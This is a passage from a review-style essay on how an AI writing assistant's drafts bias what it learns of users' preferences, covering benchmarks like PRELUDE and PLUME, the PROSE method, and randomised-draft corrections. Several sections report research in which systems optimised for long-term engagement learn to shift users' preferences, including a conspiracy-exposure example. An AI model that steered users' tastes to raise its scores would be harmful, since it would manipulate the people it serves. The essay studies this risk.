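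Retraining on generated text raises a related problem. A review of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a proof that generative models trained on their own output converge if that output is a small enough share of the training data. For an assistant that imitates final texts, unedited drafts count as its own output, and Röttger and colleagues' writers left most drafts unedited. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends the stability results to the retraining of language models. These are all mathematical results about idealised users. Perdomo and colleagues add a simulation based on real credit records, but they invented the borrowers' reactions.

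### Loops in recommender systems

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated a loop in which the users' preferences never change. Communities of 100 users chose items based on their own tastes and how high the recommender had ranked each item. The recommender trained only once in one version and retrained every round on all the choices so far in another.

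After the recommender was trained once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, and then the effect faded. With repeated retraining, the effect kept growing, but users didn't benefit correspondingly more from the items. Users whose choices converged most tended to benefit least.

Repetition therefore made things worse in their simulation, whereas it gradually repairs the error in the word-count model. A likely reason is that an editor can add what the draft lacks, while someone choosing from a ranked list can only pick an existing item, and is less likely to find the one she wants if the recommender has ranked it low. A writer who only deletes, as many of Gröner and Chiou's participants did, is perhaps more like someone choosing from a list.

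Chaney and colleagues also warn that testing a new recommender on choices people made under an old one favours systems that resemble the old one. The same should hold for drafts. If a developer scores a new assistant by how closely its drafts match past final texts, and those texts kept the old assistant's question headings, the new assistant will score better if it also writes question headings.

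*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interests can change. In the simulation, clicking on an item usually raises or lowers the user's interest in it slightly, and ignoring the item has the opposite effect. The paper proves that under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item that a system keeps showing will drift without limit. Even random recommendations caused slow drift in the simulation. Drift was much faster with a recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly and showed her the items she liked best.

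In the word-count model, a quicker learner changes the user less because it soon stops showing her long drafts. Her preference moves toward the draft, and this pull weakens as the two get closer. In the other model, she likes something more each time she accepts it, with no such limit. The first model seems more natural for length. The second could apply to format, with a user who keeps a few bulleted drafts coming to find prose tiresome. Nobody has measured which model describes people who edit.

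Neither model requires anyone to design the recommender or assistant to change its users, but optimising over many rounds can reward a system for changing them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which people with certain tastes chose more predictably and so could give a recommender more engagement. A recommender that planned for long-term engagement moved users towards those tastes. It scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. Judged by the preferences users had started with, it scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the other.

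Carroll and colleagues point out that engagement measures don't count a change in a user's preferences as good or bad. A system could completely overwrite a user's tastes and still score well as long as she stayed engaged. Edit distance doesn't account for such changes either. Carroll and colleagues limit their claims because they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and they say that nobody has yet measured how much of it occurs in practice.

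CIPHER doesn't plan ahead, but a developer could train an assistant directly to minimize PRELUDE's total edit cost. This would do no harm in the word-count model, because the quickest way to get few edits is to write 100 words. It would cause trouble when some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. An assistant that writes good bullet points and clumsy prose would need fewer corrections from users who had come to like bullet points.

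### Whose preference should count

Once the user wants 120 words, a 120-word draft is no longer obviously wrong. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of sequential decisions so that the person's reward function can change along the way, partly because of what the AI does.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who rates each later one at +100. If the system judges each action by what Bob wants at the time, its best policy over more than two steps is always to expose him. If it judges by his initial preferences, it leaves him alone, but if Bob starts as a believer, the same rule keeps him a believer. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either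 encourages influence people may not want or is so cautious that the system's best policy is often to do nothing.

The 120-word summary draft is perfect by the user's current preference, but by her initial preference it will always be 20 words too long. The initial preference seems like the right standard if she merely got used to long drafts, but not if she learned from them that her colleagues needed the reasons behind each decision. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, whose example can seem sinister or benign depending on the story told with the same mathematics. Lengths and edit distances alone therefore can't determine which preference an assistant should serve. It would help to know how the user's preference changed.

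### When many users share one assistant

A personal assistant learns from one user, but developers also train a single model on many people's responses. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the resulting feedback loop for beliefs. Each person makes noisy measurements of an unknown quantity, and the AI combines everybody's beliefs. Each person then treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, even though it already includes their own earlier belief. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI learns the beliefs that result.

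If λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, the group becomes confident of a false answer when

(number of people) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

and finds the true one otherwise. With 100 people, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough. With one person, at least one side must give the other's belief more weight than its own. On this model a personal assistant is less prone to runaway error than a shared one at the same level of trust.

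Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 language-model agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority that drew on the agents' opinions. On all four topics, the agents converged toward one extreme. The researchers then analyzed 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT through another website over a year, to test whether users' messages became less varied when a new version of the model replaced an old one.

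Variety in concepts about morality, politics or religion turned downward at all three version changes that Qiu and colleagues could examine. Other measures were less consistent. In a further analysis of the most active users, all six estimates pointed toward less variety, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The data come from ordinary use and cover what people wrote to a chatbot, but they include no record of drafts, edits or what anyone wanted.

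### Evidence from real writers

No published study appears to have followed a learning assistant and its real users over many rounds and measured whether an error in an early draft persists in later ones. Gao and colleagues left testing CIPHER with people to future work. Gröner and Chiou came closest, with ten rounds in about half an hour. Their assistant's drafts never became shorter, but the assistant had not recorded length as a preference, so the draft's influence on the editor may not have been the cause.

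Studies of personalised language models have begun to cover longer periods. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to one of three chatbots and had them discuss relationships with it for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One chatbot received a growing summary of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile from a questionnaire, and the third received no personal information. Repeated use, rather than personalisation, mainly explained changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed, but personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

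If people's final texts drift toward the assistant's style over several weeks, the drift may have nothing to do with the assistant's learning. A test of the editing loop would therefore need a control group who edit just as many drafts from an assistant that never adapts. Akbulut and colleagues' participants asked for advice and edited nothing, so the results don't show how large either effect would be in writing.

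The assistant's drafts may also become less varied. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 3,000 cases, with and without a user profile and stored memories, and found that personalisation could reduce the variety of responses and suppress useful alternatives. A user who never sees a summary in paragraphs has fewer chances to discover that she prefers one. The tests looked at models' outputs and did not follow users over time.

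*UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that a user has a stable preference and treats each intervention as a noisy sign of which way it lies. It combines many interventions to steer the model. In the word-count model, this works well against anchoring because an anchored user still cuts in the right direction. It can't recover the tolerant user's preference once she has stopped editing, and its assumption of stability is wrong for the user whose preference shifts. Combining many edits removes random noise, but not a bias that every draft introduces in the same direction.

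Longer records exist for scientific writing. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) compared researchers' abstracts with GPT-revised versions, month by month. After the release of ChatGPT, GPT adopters' abstracts grew more similar to the revised versions, while non-adopters' abstracts stayed about as similar as before. The convergence appeared among men but not significantly among women. It may mean that writers came to like GPT's style, or only that GPT wrote more of their abstracts. In either case the loop is incomplete, because GPT was not learning from each researcher.

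Jo and Raghavan found some contrary evidence when they traced their story writers' texts through the session. The texts grew steadily more varied and more like the stories of people who had written alone. Writers who return to a text several times may therefore remove more of the draft each time, as the anchoring model predicts. The early part of the trend is uncertain because the analysis included only texts that had reached 200 words, and the writers who reached that length first may have differed from the rest.

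An experimenter could test the word-count model by giving comparable users first drafts of either 50 or 200 words, letting the assistant learn from their edits for several weeks, and comparing the final draft lengths. If anchoring is the only influence, both groups should approach 100 words. If users accept drafts within 30 words of their preferred length, the groups would end at 70 and 130 words. If users' preferences shift, the groups would end at 90 and 120. A lasting difference would show that the first draft had a permanent effect, even if users had stopped editing.

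## Removing the editing step

The most direct way to keep a draft from influencing a user is to never show it to her. The assistant then has to learn from samples she wrote independently. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues proposed this in *PREDICT* and developed it further in their 2025 paper, which presents a benchmark, PLUME, and an inference method, PROSE.

### A benchmark without edits

PLUME ("Preference Learning from User Memos and Emails") keeps PRELUDE's two tasks, summarising articles and turning notes into emails. In each round, a simulated user played by GPT-4o writes the text herself. The assistant separately writes its own version, compares the two, and updates its description of what she wants.

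Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give four reasons for dropping the edits. The assistant can learn something every time a user writes her own text, but almost nothing when she accepts a draft. Nobody has to decide whether a draft is good enough to leave alone. Scores rise gradually as the assistant satisfies more preferences, which makes a good method easier to tell from an excellent one. Finally, the assistant can't influence what the user writes.

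Only the last of the four reasons concerns the distortion that drafts cause, and the evidence given for it is the hot-dog example. The other three would be good reasons to drop the edits even if drafts didn't influence users.

PLUME also replaces PRELUDE's preferences, which overlapped and sometimes described what a language model writes anyway, such as a "clear" email. Each PLUME user has four preferences that a model wouldn't usually follow unprompted. For encyclopedia pages, the user wants summaries that rhyme, contain modern slang, use semicolons wherever possible and read like a screenplay. PLUME also tells the assistant which user it is writing for, so the assistant can't confuse one type of document with another, as CIPHER did.

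The new preferences make it much easier to compare methods, because knowing them makes a bigger difference to the score. On a scale from −2 to 2 for how well a text follows the user's preferences, PRELUDE's emails scored 0.86 when the model knew none of the preferences and 1.57 when it knew all of them. PLUME's emails scored −0.91 and 1.95. But few people have some of the new preferences, such as wanting screenplays to rhyme. A draft probably has the most influence on features that a user hardly cares about, and PLUME's users care strongly about everything on their lists.

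### How PROSE works

PROSE ("Preference Reasoning by Observing and Synthesizing Examples") still has the assistant draft each text, but only for its own use. It follows these steps for each new sample:

1. The assistant retrieves up to three of the user's earlier samples from relevant tasks, along with the preferences it inferred from them, and condenses those preferences into one description.
2. It writes a hidden attempt at the current task, following that description. If it has no earlier samples, it writes without one.
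3. It compares the attempt with the text the user wrote for the same task, and revises the description to account for the differences. The prompt asks for as few changes as possible.
4. It makes another attempt from the revised description and compares again, for up to five revisions. It stops early if the description no longer changes or if the attempt matches the user's text exactly, which will almost never happen with prose.
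5. It splits the descriptions into components, such as "use emojis", and scores each one against the user's earlier samples, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to 2 (strongly confirms). It drops components whose average score falls below a threshold, which was 0.5 when GPT-4o was the assistant.
6. It stores the task, the user's text and the remaining components for later rounds.

In the hot-dog example, the hidden attempt would contain four questions and the user's own text would contain none, so the questions would be one of the differences the assistant has to explain. They aren't a difference when the user edits a draft, because they appear in both the draft and the edited version.

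Revising the description doesn't by itself remove a wrong guess, because PROSE pools the components of every version, including the first. "Question answering style" would still be in the pool after the assistant had removed it from the description. The check in step 5 has to remove it from the pool, and should do so if the user's earlier samples are in plain paragraphs. The check also removes any component that the samples neither support nor contradict, because it scores 0.

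The check removes preferences that fit only one document, such as including personal details about characters. It can also remove useful ones. One user liked rhetorical questions, but PROSE inferred that she wanted them "sparingly" and then discarded the preference entirely because her samples had too many to match.

When users write without a draft, the assistant's format stays out of their text, but PROSE can still miss the format they chose. One simulated user wanted questions and answers, personification, archaic language and a podcast style. By the second revision, PROSE's description of these preferences mentioned a podcast and archaic language. After five revisions, it included "frequent rhetorical questions" and a clear narrative arc, but not a question-and-answer structure.

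*PREDICT* describes an earlier version of the method with at most three revisions. It also applies the method to a small grid on which a user picks up objects of preferred colours and shapes. The assistant doesn't influence the user's route, and it then has to collect what she would have collected. On a scale where 0 means knowing nothing about the user's tastes and 100 means knowing them fully, the method scored 66 points more than an assistant trained to copy users' moves. So comparing an attempt with the user's own behaviour isn't specific to writing.

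### How well PROSE did

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE with four language models as the assistant. Each assistant received five samples from each of nine simulated users, five of whom wanted summaries and four of whom wanted emails. The researchers compared PROSE with CIPHER and with in-context examples, which means putting the user's past texts in the prompt and asking for a new text in the same style.

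The table shows how well the assistant's texts followed the user's preferences, on a scale where 0 is the score of a model given no preferences and 100 is the score of a model given the true ones. The figures are calculated from the published scores and averaged over summaries and emails, with CIPHER retrieving one past context.

| Assistant | CIPHER | PROSE | In-context examples | PROSE and examples |
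|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30 | 59 | 85 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46 | 78 | 85 | 90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46 | 74 | 84 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 39 | 83 | 82 | 91 |
| Average | 40 | 73 | 84 | 88 |

PROSE beat CIPHER by 33 points on average, but showing the model the user's past texts as in-context examples worked better than either. PROSE needs a capable model to draw the right conclusions, and it matched in-context examples only with GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models. Combining PROSE with the examples gave the best average, but adding PROSE's description didn't help the smallest model.

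In-context examples did best when the user had strong preferences about structure, such as wanting the style of a tweet, while PROSE did best with preferences about tone, such as wanting a "sharply critical" email. A model can copy a layout from an example without describing it, but PROSE has to put the layout into words. Format is also what users are most likely to leave uncorrected when they stop editing once a draft is good enough. An assistant that has independent samples may therefore do better to keep them than to rely only on a description of them.

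The user can read and correct the description, and it takes up much less of the prompt than the examples do (around 500 characters with GPT-4o, compared with more than 6,000). But producing it through repeated attempts and checks used about six times as many tokens as a version that made a single inference.

Sixteen people also compared pairs of finished texts for two of the preference sets in each task. They chose the combination of PROSE and examples over CIPHER 91.8% of the time, and over examples alone 69.4% of the time. These results agree with the automatic scores. But the judges didn't compare PROSE on its own with anything, and no assistant learned the judges' own preferences from their writing.

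### What the 33 points measure

The 33-point lead doesn't measure the benefit of removing edits, because neither method learned from edits in this comparison. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues adapted CIPHER to PLUME, so both methods learned from texts that the user had written without an assistant's draft.

About 21 of the 33 points in PROSE's lead came from rewording the prompts, since a version that worked like CIPHER but used PROSE's prompts scored 61 on average. The rest came from PROSE's repeated attempts and its checks against earlier samples.

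The hidden attempt contributed less than its place in the method might suggest. PROSE scored 58 when it had no hidden attempt to compare with the user's text and 62 when it had one. With GPT-4o, a single attempt didn't help. Most of the benefit came from revising the description several times. A capable model can evidently learn quite a lot from the independent sample alone.

PROSE also produced better texts than CIPHER, although its descriptions of the user's preferences were only slightly more accurate. On a 0-to-4 scale of similarity to the true descriptions, PROSE's averaged 1.49 and those from the better version of CIPHER averaged 1.46. For emails, CIPHER's descriptions were closer. With GPT-4o, CIPHER's descriptions were only about 60 characters long, half the length of the true ones, so they may have been accurate but too brief to guide the writing.

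PROSE also did well on the original PRELUDE, where both methods learned from edits. On summaries, simulated users made fewer changes with PROSE. The average edit distance was about 9, compared with 34 for the better version of CIPHER and 108 for no learning. On emails, the two methods were about equal. PROSE's advantage therefore doesn't depend on independent samples.

The results for in-context examples are more suggestive. For summaries on PRELUDE, the examples raised the score for following preferences only from −0.74 to −0.71, while on PLUME they added 84 of a possible 100 points. One would expect this gap if edited texts made poor examples because they kept so much of the assistant's drafts.

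But PLUME changed the preferences as well as the procedure, and a preference as odd as wanting rhyming screenplays is very easy to see in an example. The near-total failure on PRELUDE is also hard to attribute to features retained from the draft alone, because those users had still edited the texts to fit their preferences. Gao and colleagues, using a different model and prompts, found that including past edits in the prompt did help with summaries.

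A fair test would compare an assistant that learns from edits of its drafts with one that learns from independent samples, keeping the inference method, the preferences and the number of texts the same. Each assistant would then write new texts for the users to judge. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues created a version of PRELUDE without editing that kept the original preferences, but they used it only to study how well the measures of success agreed. It is still unknown how much removing edits helps.

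Even that test would need real people. The simulated user in PLUME gets the same prompt as the assistant, but with the true preferences in place of the inferred ones and an instruction to "heavily emphasize" them. Its samples therefore show every preference strongly, without the haste or inconsistency of a person's writing. When GPT-4o is also the assistant, the user and the assistant are the same model with slightly different instructions. Gröner and Chiou found that GPT-4o needed only one edited example to adapt to a simulated user and then stopped improving, but learned much less from people's edits. The 73 points for PROSE could fall considerably with human writers.

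### Measuring success without edits

Removing the editing step also removes the most convenient measure of success, edit distance. In the test that gave assistants different subsets of a simulated user's preferences, the accuracy of those preferences had a correlation of −0.43 with edit distance. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had the user write her own text from the article or notes instead of editing, the correlation was −0.09.

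Edit distance works better when the user edits the draft, because the final text keeps most of the draft's wording and the remaining differences are mostly changes the user chose to make. Two texts written separately, like the two hot-dog haiku, will differ in almost every sentence even if their writers want exactly the same style.

However, part of the −0.43 comes from the user's decision to accept or reject each draft. The assistants that knew more preferences presumably had more drafts accepted, and each accepted draft counted as a distance of zero. The correlation was therefore stronger with editing partly because the procedure doesn't count the faults in acceptable drafts.

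PLUME's replacement is the score that runs from −2 to 2. A language model reads the text and judges, for each component of the user's true preference, whether the text clearly exhibits it (2), clearly contradicts it (−2) or falls somewhere in between. The score is the average:

score = (judgement₁ + judgement₂ + … + judgementₖ) / k

With k = 4, a summary that clearly rhymes, uses slang and is full of semicolons but is clearly not a screenplay scores (2 + 2 + 2 − 2) / 4 = 1. This score doesn't require the two texts to share any wording. Its correlation with preference accuracy was 0.42 with editing and 0.45 without. On PLUME, it had a correlation of 0.73 with a five-point rating of how closely the inferred description resembled the true one.

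The new score is seriously limited because it requires the user's true preferences. A researcher can supply those for a simulated user, but a developer doesn't have them for a real one. PRELUDE's edit distance is a poor guide to what users want, but any product that logs edits can compute it. A developer who relied on independent samples alone would have to ask users to rate the assistant's texts or choose between them.

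The score also covers only the preferences on the list. A user who wants a "style targeted to young children" has no listed preference about format, so the edited hot-dog summary could get full marks with all four questions still in it. The measure, designed for a benchmark without edits, would then miss the error that motivated removing them. PLUME reduces this problem for summaries by giving every user a preferred structure, so a wrong format lowers the score, but it gives users no such preference for emails. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say that their measures have difficulty detecting irrelevant preferences in general.

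PLUME can still be useful for testing how well a model follows preferences it already knows, and such a test doesn't require a user to write anything. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) uses PLUME's tasks this way, with 125 summaries and 100 emails. It gives the model the preferences directly and tries to make the model follow them by adjusting its internal activity.

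### Whether users have to write from scratch

Gröner and Chiou object that the assistant will probably be worse to use if people have to write summaries from scratch. People who use a writing assistant presumably want to write less, and the eye surgeons in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues took nearly twice as long to answer without a draft.

The burden on the user depends on how many samples the assistant needs. PLUME's assistants received five per user, and in *PREDICT* the first example brought the largest improvement. At the surgeons' speed, writing five answers unaided would take about two minutes longer than writing five with drafts. But the surgeons' unaided answers were only about a sentence long, and a page of prose takes far more work. A user would also need to write separate samples for each type of text. Five for each of PLUME's nine types would be 45 texts, which is a lot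 to write before the assistant becomes useful.

Asking users to write samples may try their patience and also produce poor evidence of their preferences. They have little reason to take care when writing for a setup screen, so the assistant might learn a style they use only when they want to be finished.

A better answer to the objection is that most people have already written plenty. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that methods based on edits ignore what an assistant could learn from how users complete writing tasks on their own. Old emails and documents are examples of such work, and using them requires no extra writing from the user. She also wrote them for real readers, unlike a sample written on request.

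PROSE would suit email replies especially well, because it needs a task the assistant can attempt itself, and a sent reply usually comes with the message it answered. The assistant could write a hidden reply to that message and compare it with the one the user sent. A finished report is harder, because the notes behind it may be gone. In that case, the assistant could use the report as an in-context example, or infer preferences from the text alone, as in the version of PROSE that scored 58.

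Replies also depend on things the assistant doesn't know about, such as a telephone call that morning. If a reply mentions the call, the assistant might wrongly infer that the user likes to mention telephone calls. PROSE's check against other samples should remove many such errors, since few of the user's other replies will mention a call.

Researchers at Apple developed PROSE, which the company has published as research. The accompanying code, *ml-predict*, runs the PLUME experiments. 9to5Mac's *Apple explores new technique to make AI better match users’ writing styles* (2025) presented the method as a proposed solution to generic-sounding AI writing. PROSE's value for real correspondence would depend on how well people's past writing represents what they want now, which a benchmark with invented users can't measure.

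*Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) gives some indication of what a model can do with a user's profile. Two language-model judges chose between a human-written text and a paraphrase by Claude, which had the user's unmodified profile. Their choices split almost evenly overall, but the judges often disagreed with each other, so the even split may mean only that they had little basis for choosing. When Flan-T5 wrote the paraphrases, both judges preferred the human text in 141 of 249 cases and disagreed in another 85.

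Learning from old writing also raises privacy questions. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say that developers should get users' explicit consent before inferring their preferences. An archive of replies also contains messages from other people, who have not consented.

### What old writing can get wrong

An archive may not contain the kind of text the user wants help with. Someone with ten thousand emails may never have summarised a scientific paper for children, and her emails to colleagues are a poor guide to how she would do it. PLUME doesn't test this, because its samples always match the type of text the assistant has to write next. The problem is probably worst for people who want an assistant because they avoid a certain kind of writing.

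Old writing also reflects the user's skill and patience. Most of the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues preferred the machine's paragraph to their own. For those whose own writing seemed least confident, the machine's version raised readers' ratings of their confidence by 18.3 points out of 100, compared with 2.6 for those who already seemed confident. An assistant that learned from the first group's own paragraphs would keep making them sound unsure. Some of them might want that because they were unsure, but others may simply have had trouble finding the words.

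A user can partly correct this by choosing which texts the assistant learns from. If she picks ten emails she thinks are good, they are better evidence of her preferences than everything in her sent folder, because she has judged them. She might still overlook habits she dislikes.

The most awkward problem is that AI may have helped write the user's archive of email and documents. Röttger and colleagues say that hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much of an ordinary person's archive was written with that help. A developer can't work it out from the number of users alone, since one person may use an assistant for every email and another only for one cover letter a year.

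Text that a user writes and a model then polishes can also misrepresent the user. Röttger and colleagues compared how readers perceived writers, on 20 attributes such as confidence and optimism, from the writers' own paragraphs and from AI versions. Perceptions shifted by 10.5 points on average when the model had only the writer's rating of a political proposition, and still shifted by 4.8 points when it had the writer's full paragraph to rewrite. AI assistance also made writers seem more alike on most attributes, so an archive of polished text may hide some of the differences that a personal assistant is supposed to learn.

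A small calculation shows how machine drafts could distort an archive. Suppose that a user puts bullet points in 5% of what she writes alone. If 30% of her stored texts began as drafts with bullet points, and she kept the bullet points in 60% of those, they will appear in

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.215

of the archive, or more than four times as often as in her own writing. These numbers are invented, but the share of machine-assisted text doesn't have to be large to outweigh a habit that the user rarely shows on her own.

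PROSE's check against earlier samples would help as long as only a minority of the stored texts had begun as the assistant's drafts. Suppose it compares the preference "use bullet points" with three samples chosen at random, and scores each one 2 if it has bullet points and −2 if it doesn't. The average must be above 0.5 to pass, so at least two of the three must have them. With bullet points in 21.5% of the archive, the preference would pass about 12% of the time. If every stored text had begun as a bulleted draft, it would pass about 65% of the time. PROSE looks for relevant samples rather than random ones, so it could easily retrieve three that came from the same assistant.

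A developer could use only a user's texts from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. That would exclude most machine drafts, but the texts are now almost four years old, and younger users may have little from that time except schoolwork. The texts also wouldn't reflect what a user has learned since then, or any changes in her job, readers or taste.

An assistant may start with samples the user wrote without its help, but once it begins drafting emails for her, the drafts she accepts and sends are saved with her other sent mail. If the assistant later treats one of those emails as an independent sample, it is again learning from its own draft, this time without a stored copy to show what she changed. Developers whose assistants learn from past writing therefore need to record which texts began as the assistant's drafts and keep those drafts with them.

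## Keeping drafts while limiting their influence

Most people open a writing assistant because they want a draft, so few products could stop showing one. A developer can instead vary the drafts at random, measure how much they influence the final texts, and correct for that influence.

### Randomised drafts

Suppose an assistant summarises meetings for a large group of similar users. For a few weeks it starts each summary, at random, with a draft of either 80 or 200 words. The final texts average 95 words after a short draft and 155 after a long one. The anchoring index is

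a = (155 − 95) / (200 − 80) = 0.5

If a final text is a mixture of the user's preference and the draft, as in the word-count model, then

preference = (final text − a · draft) / (1 − a)

The short drafts give (95 − 0.5 × 80) / 0.5 = 110 words. The long drafts also give 110, but this doesn't confirm the model, because a straight line fits any two points. On average, users would neither cut nor extend a 110-word draft. An assistant that imitated the final texts would learn to write 125 words, their overall average.

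The draft lengths have to be random because an assistant usually has some reason for what it writes. If it wrote longer drafts after complicated meetings, the final texts would be longer partly because the meetings needed it, and the index would be too high.

The method needs a lot of texts. If final texts typically differ from their group's average by 40 words, 50 texts in each group give an estimated preference of 110 words, give or take 18. One user who wrote a summary every working day would take about five months to produce those 100 texts. The margin of error also widens as the pull gets stronger, because the formula divides by 1 − a. With an index of 0.9, an error of one word in both averages shifts the estimate by ten words. Meanwhile, users get drafts of the wrong length, and in this example they cut 45 words from each long draft and add 15 to each short one.

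Recommender research has used the same design for ratings. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reports that moving the displayed prediction by one star on a five-star scale moved users' own ratings by about 0.35 stars (an anchoring index of 0.35). No published study appears to have randomised an assistant's drafts to infer what its users want.

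### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the pull is linear, so each extra word in the draft adds the same amount to the final text. A user who wants 100 words but tolerates 30 either way breaks this assumption. She leaves the 80-word draft alone and cuts the 200-word draft to 130. The formula then gives a preference of 80 words because that is the draft she didn't change. A third draft length would expose the problem. She would cut a 140-word draft to 130, while a straight line through the other two results predicts 105.

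*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* found that ratings moved linearly over the range tested. But Adomavicius and colleagues also describe a model in which people conform to earlier ratings close to their own view and react against those far from it. Similarly, someone who gets a 600-word summary of a ten-minute meeting may cut it to 60 words out of irritation.

The formula can also mislead when users differ. Suppose half of them want 100 words and have an anchoring index of 0.2, while the other half want 150 words and have an index of 0.8. Their final texts still average 95 words after short drafts and 155 after long ones, so the formula still gives 110, but their average preference is 125. People who edit heavily count for more in the result than people who rarely edit.

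The formula also assumes that the draft doesn't change the preference itself. If a longer draft convinces users that their colleagues need the reasons behind each decision, the formula treats this as part of the pull and removes it. To test for a lasting change, the developer could wait a week and then ask both groups to write a summary without a draft. If those who had seen long drafts now wrote 100 words and the others 76, the 24-word difference would be a fifth of the original difference between the drafts. The developer should compare the groups with each other rather than with the 110 words, because people tend to write less when they have to write everything themselves. Adomavicius and colleagues say that little research has examined how long the effect on ratings lasts, and suggest testing it after delays of a day to a month.

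Finally, the formula handles one measurable feature at a time. A 200-word draft contains more facts than an 80-word draft, and users may be keeping the facts rather than the length. The formula also assumes that a feature that is either present or absent is as easy to add as to delete. In the earlier example where half the users wanted the reasons, 60% of final texts had them when the draft did and 10% when it didn't. The index is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%, instead of 50%, and randomising the drafts doesn't correct that error.

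### Writing before seeing the draft

Other designs are meant to weaken the draft's influence or to collect evidence free of it. Some help when a user stops editing early, others when the user's judgement has shifted toward the draft. None restores a preference that earlier drafts have already changed.

Table: six designs and the published evidence that they help an assistant learn preferences.

| Design | Influence it mainly addresses | Evidence for preference inference |
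|---|---|---|
| User writes a few lines first | Shifted judgement | Untested |
| Occasional tasks without a draft | Early stopping and shifted judgement | Simulated users, and only without any drafts |
| Several contrasting drafts | Early stopping | Rankings of drafts predicted later preferences |
| Questions about retained features | Early stopping | Untested |
| Inferred preference shown for correction | Early stopping | Untested |
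| Less weight on unedited passages | Early stopping | Simulated users |

In a write-first design, the assistant asks the user for a few lines or an outline before it shows a draft. She might type "two short paragraphs, decisions only", or write the opening sentence herself. She then reads the draft with her own ideas in mind, and the assistant has a record of what she wanted before she saw it. But editing is still tedious, so if she asks for paragraphs and gets bullet points, she may accept them anyway.

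People who commit to an answer can still change it after seeing an AI's suggestion. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. Across 560 cases, the final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Some of that movement may have been sensible, since the AI could be right, but experts moved toward the AI's estimate whether it would improve or worsen their own. An assistant that collects an outline before showing a draft should therefore learn from the outline itself, because the draft can still influence the final text.

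Writing before using an assistant can lead to worse work when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people write an essay arguing for a decision, based on conflicting documents about a contaminated town. Some had a chatbot throughout, some only for the first or last third of the time, and some not at all. With ten minutes, those who got the chatbot late had the lowest average score, 1.86, compared with 3.80 for those who had it only at the start. With 30 minutes, the late group averaged 5.77 and the early group 4.51, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

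Zhi and colleagues scored the arguments in the essays, so their results don't show whether writing first brings a text closer to its writer's taste. The results probably also overstate the burden of writing an outline, since people with ten minutes worked alone for more than six, while writing a few lines takes less than one minute. Still, hurried users' edits need the most correction, and these users would have the strongest reason to skip the outline.

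Some users like to write first. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool that helps people reply to others in online mental health communities. One participant felt most ownership when they wrote a response and then had the AI strengthen it, and another wished the tool had worked that way. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), as its title indicates, links ownership to how much people write before the AI does. Neither work tested how well an assistant predicts users' preferences, which is a separate question from whether users feel a text is their own.

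The assistant could also show less of its draft. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion, and their texts were more like the AI's when they had seen it. The effect came mainly from an analytical task, where the AI gave a complete answer. It was smaller in a creative task, where the AI gave only a scaffold to build on. The tasks differed in other ways, so the scaffold may not be the reason for the smaller effect. An outline can also contain a wrong guess about format, such as four question headings, even with no text under them.

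### Occasional tasks without a draft

An assistant could withhold its draft for, say, one email in 20. The user would write these emails without a draft to influence them, which would give the assistant samples that are more recent than an archive and come from the user's real tasks. Any taste the user has acquired from earlier drafts could still affect the samples.

At five emails a day, this produces one sample every four working days, so it would take about a month to collect the five that PLUME's assistants received for each user. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding a few texts the user wrote unaided to a record of edits improves what an assistant infers about real people.

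Some evidence suggests that the unaided texts would contain something the edits miss. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) compared texts that people wrote alone with model-written drafts that the same people edited for personal style. The edited texts remained closer to the model's style than to the people's own. Many participants still wanted to edit drafts in future, and those who valued the convenience tended to want to use the model again, so a product that often withheld drafts would probably annoy them.

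A user who expects a draft and gets a blank page may write something hasty, especially if she is busy. The developer could let her ask for the draft, but then the emails she writes unaided would mostly be easy ones. Unaided texts are also short partly because writing takes effort, as with the eye surgeons' one-sentence answers, so they are better evidence of the format and tone she prefers than of the length.

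### Several drafts to choose from

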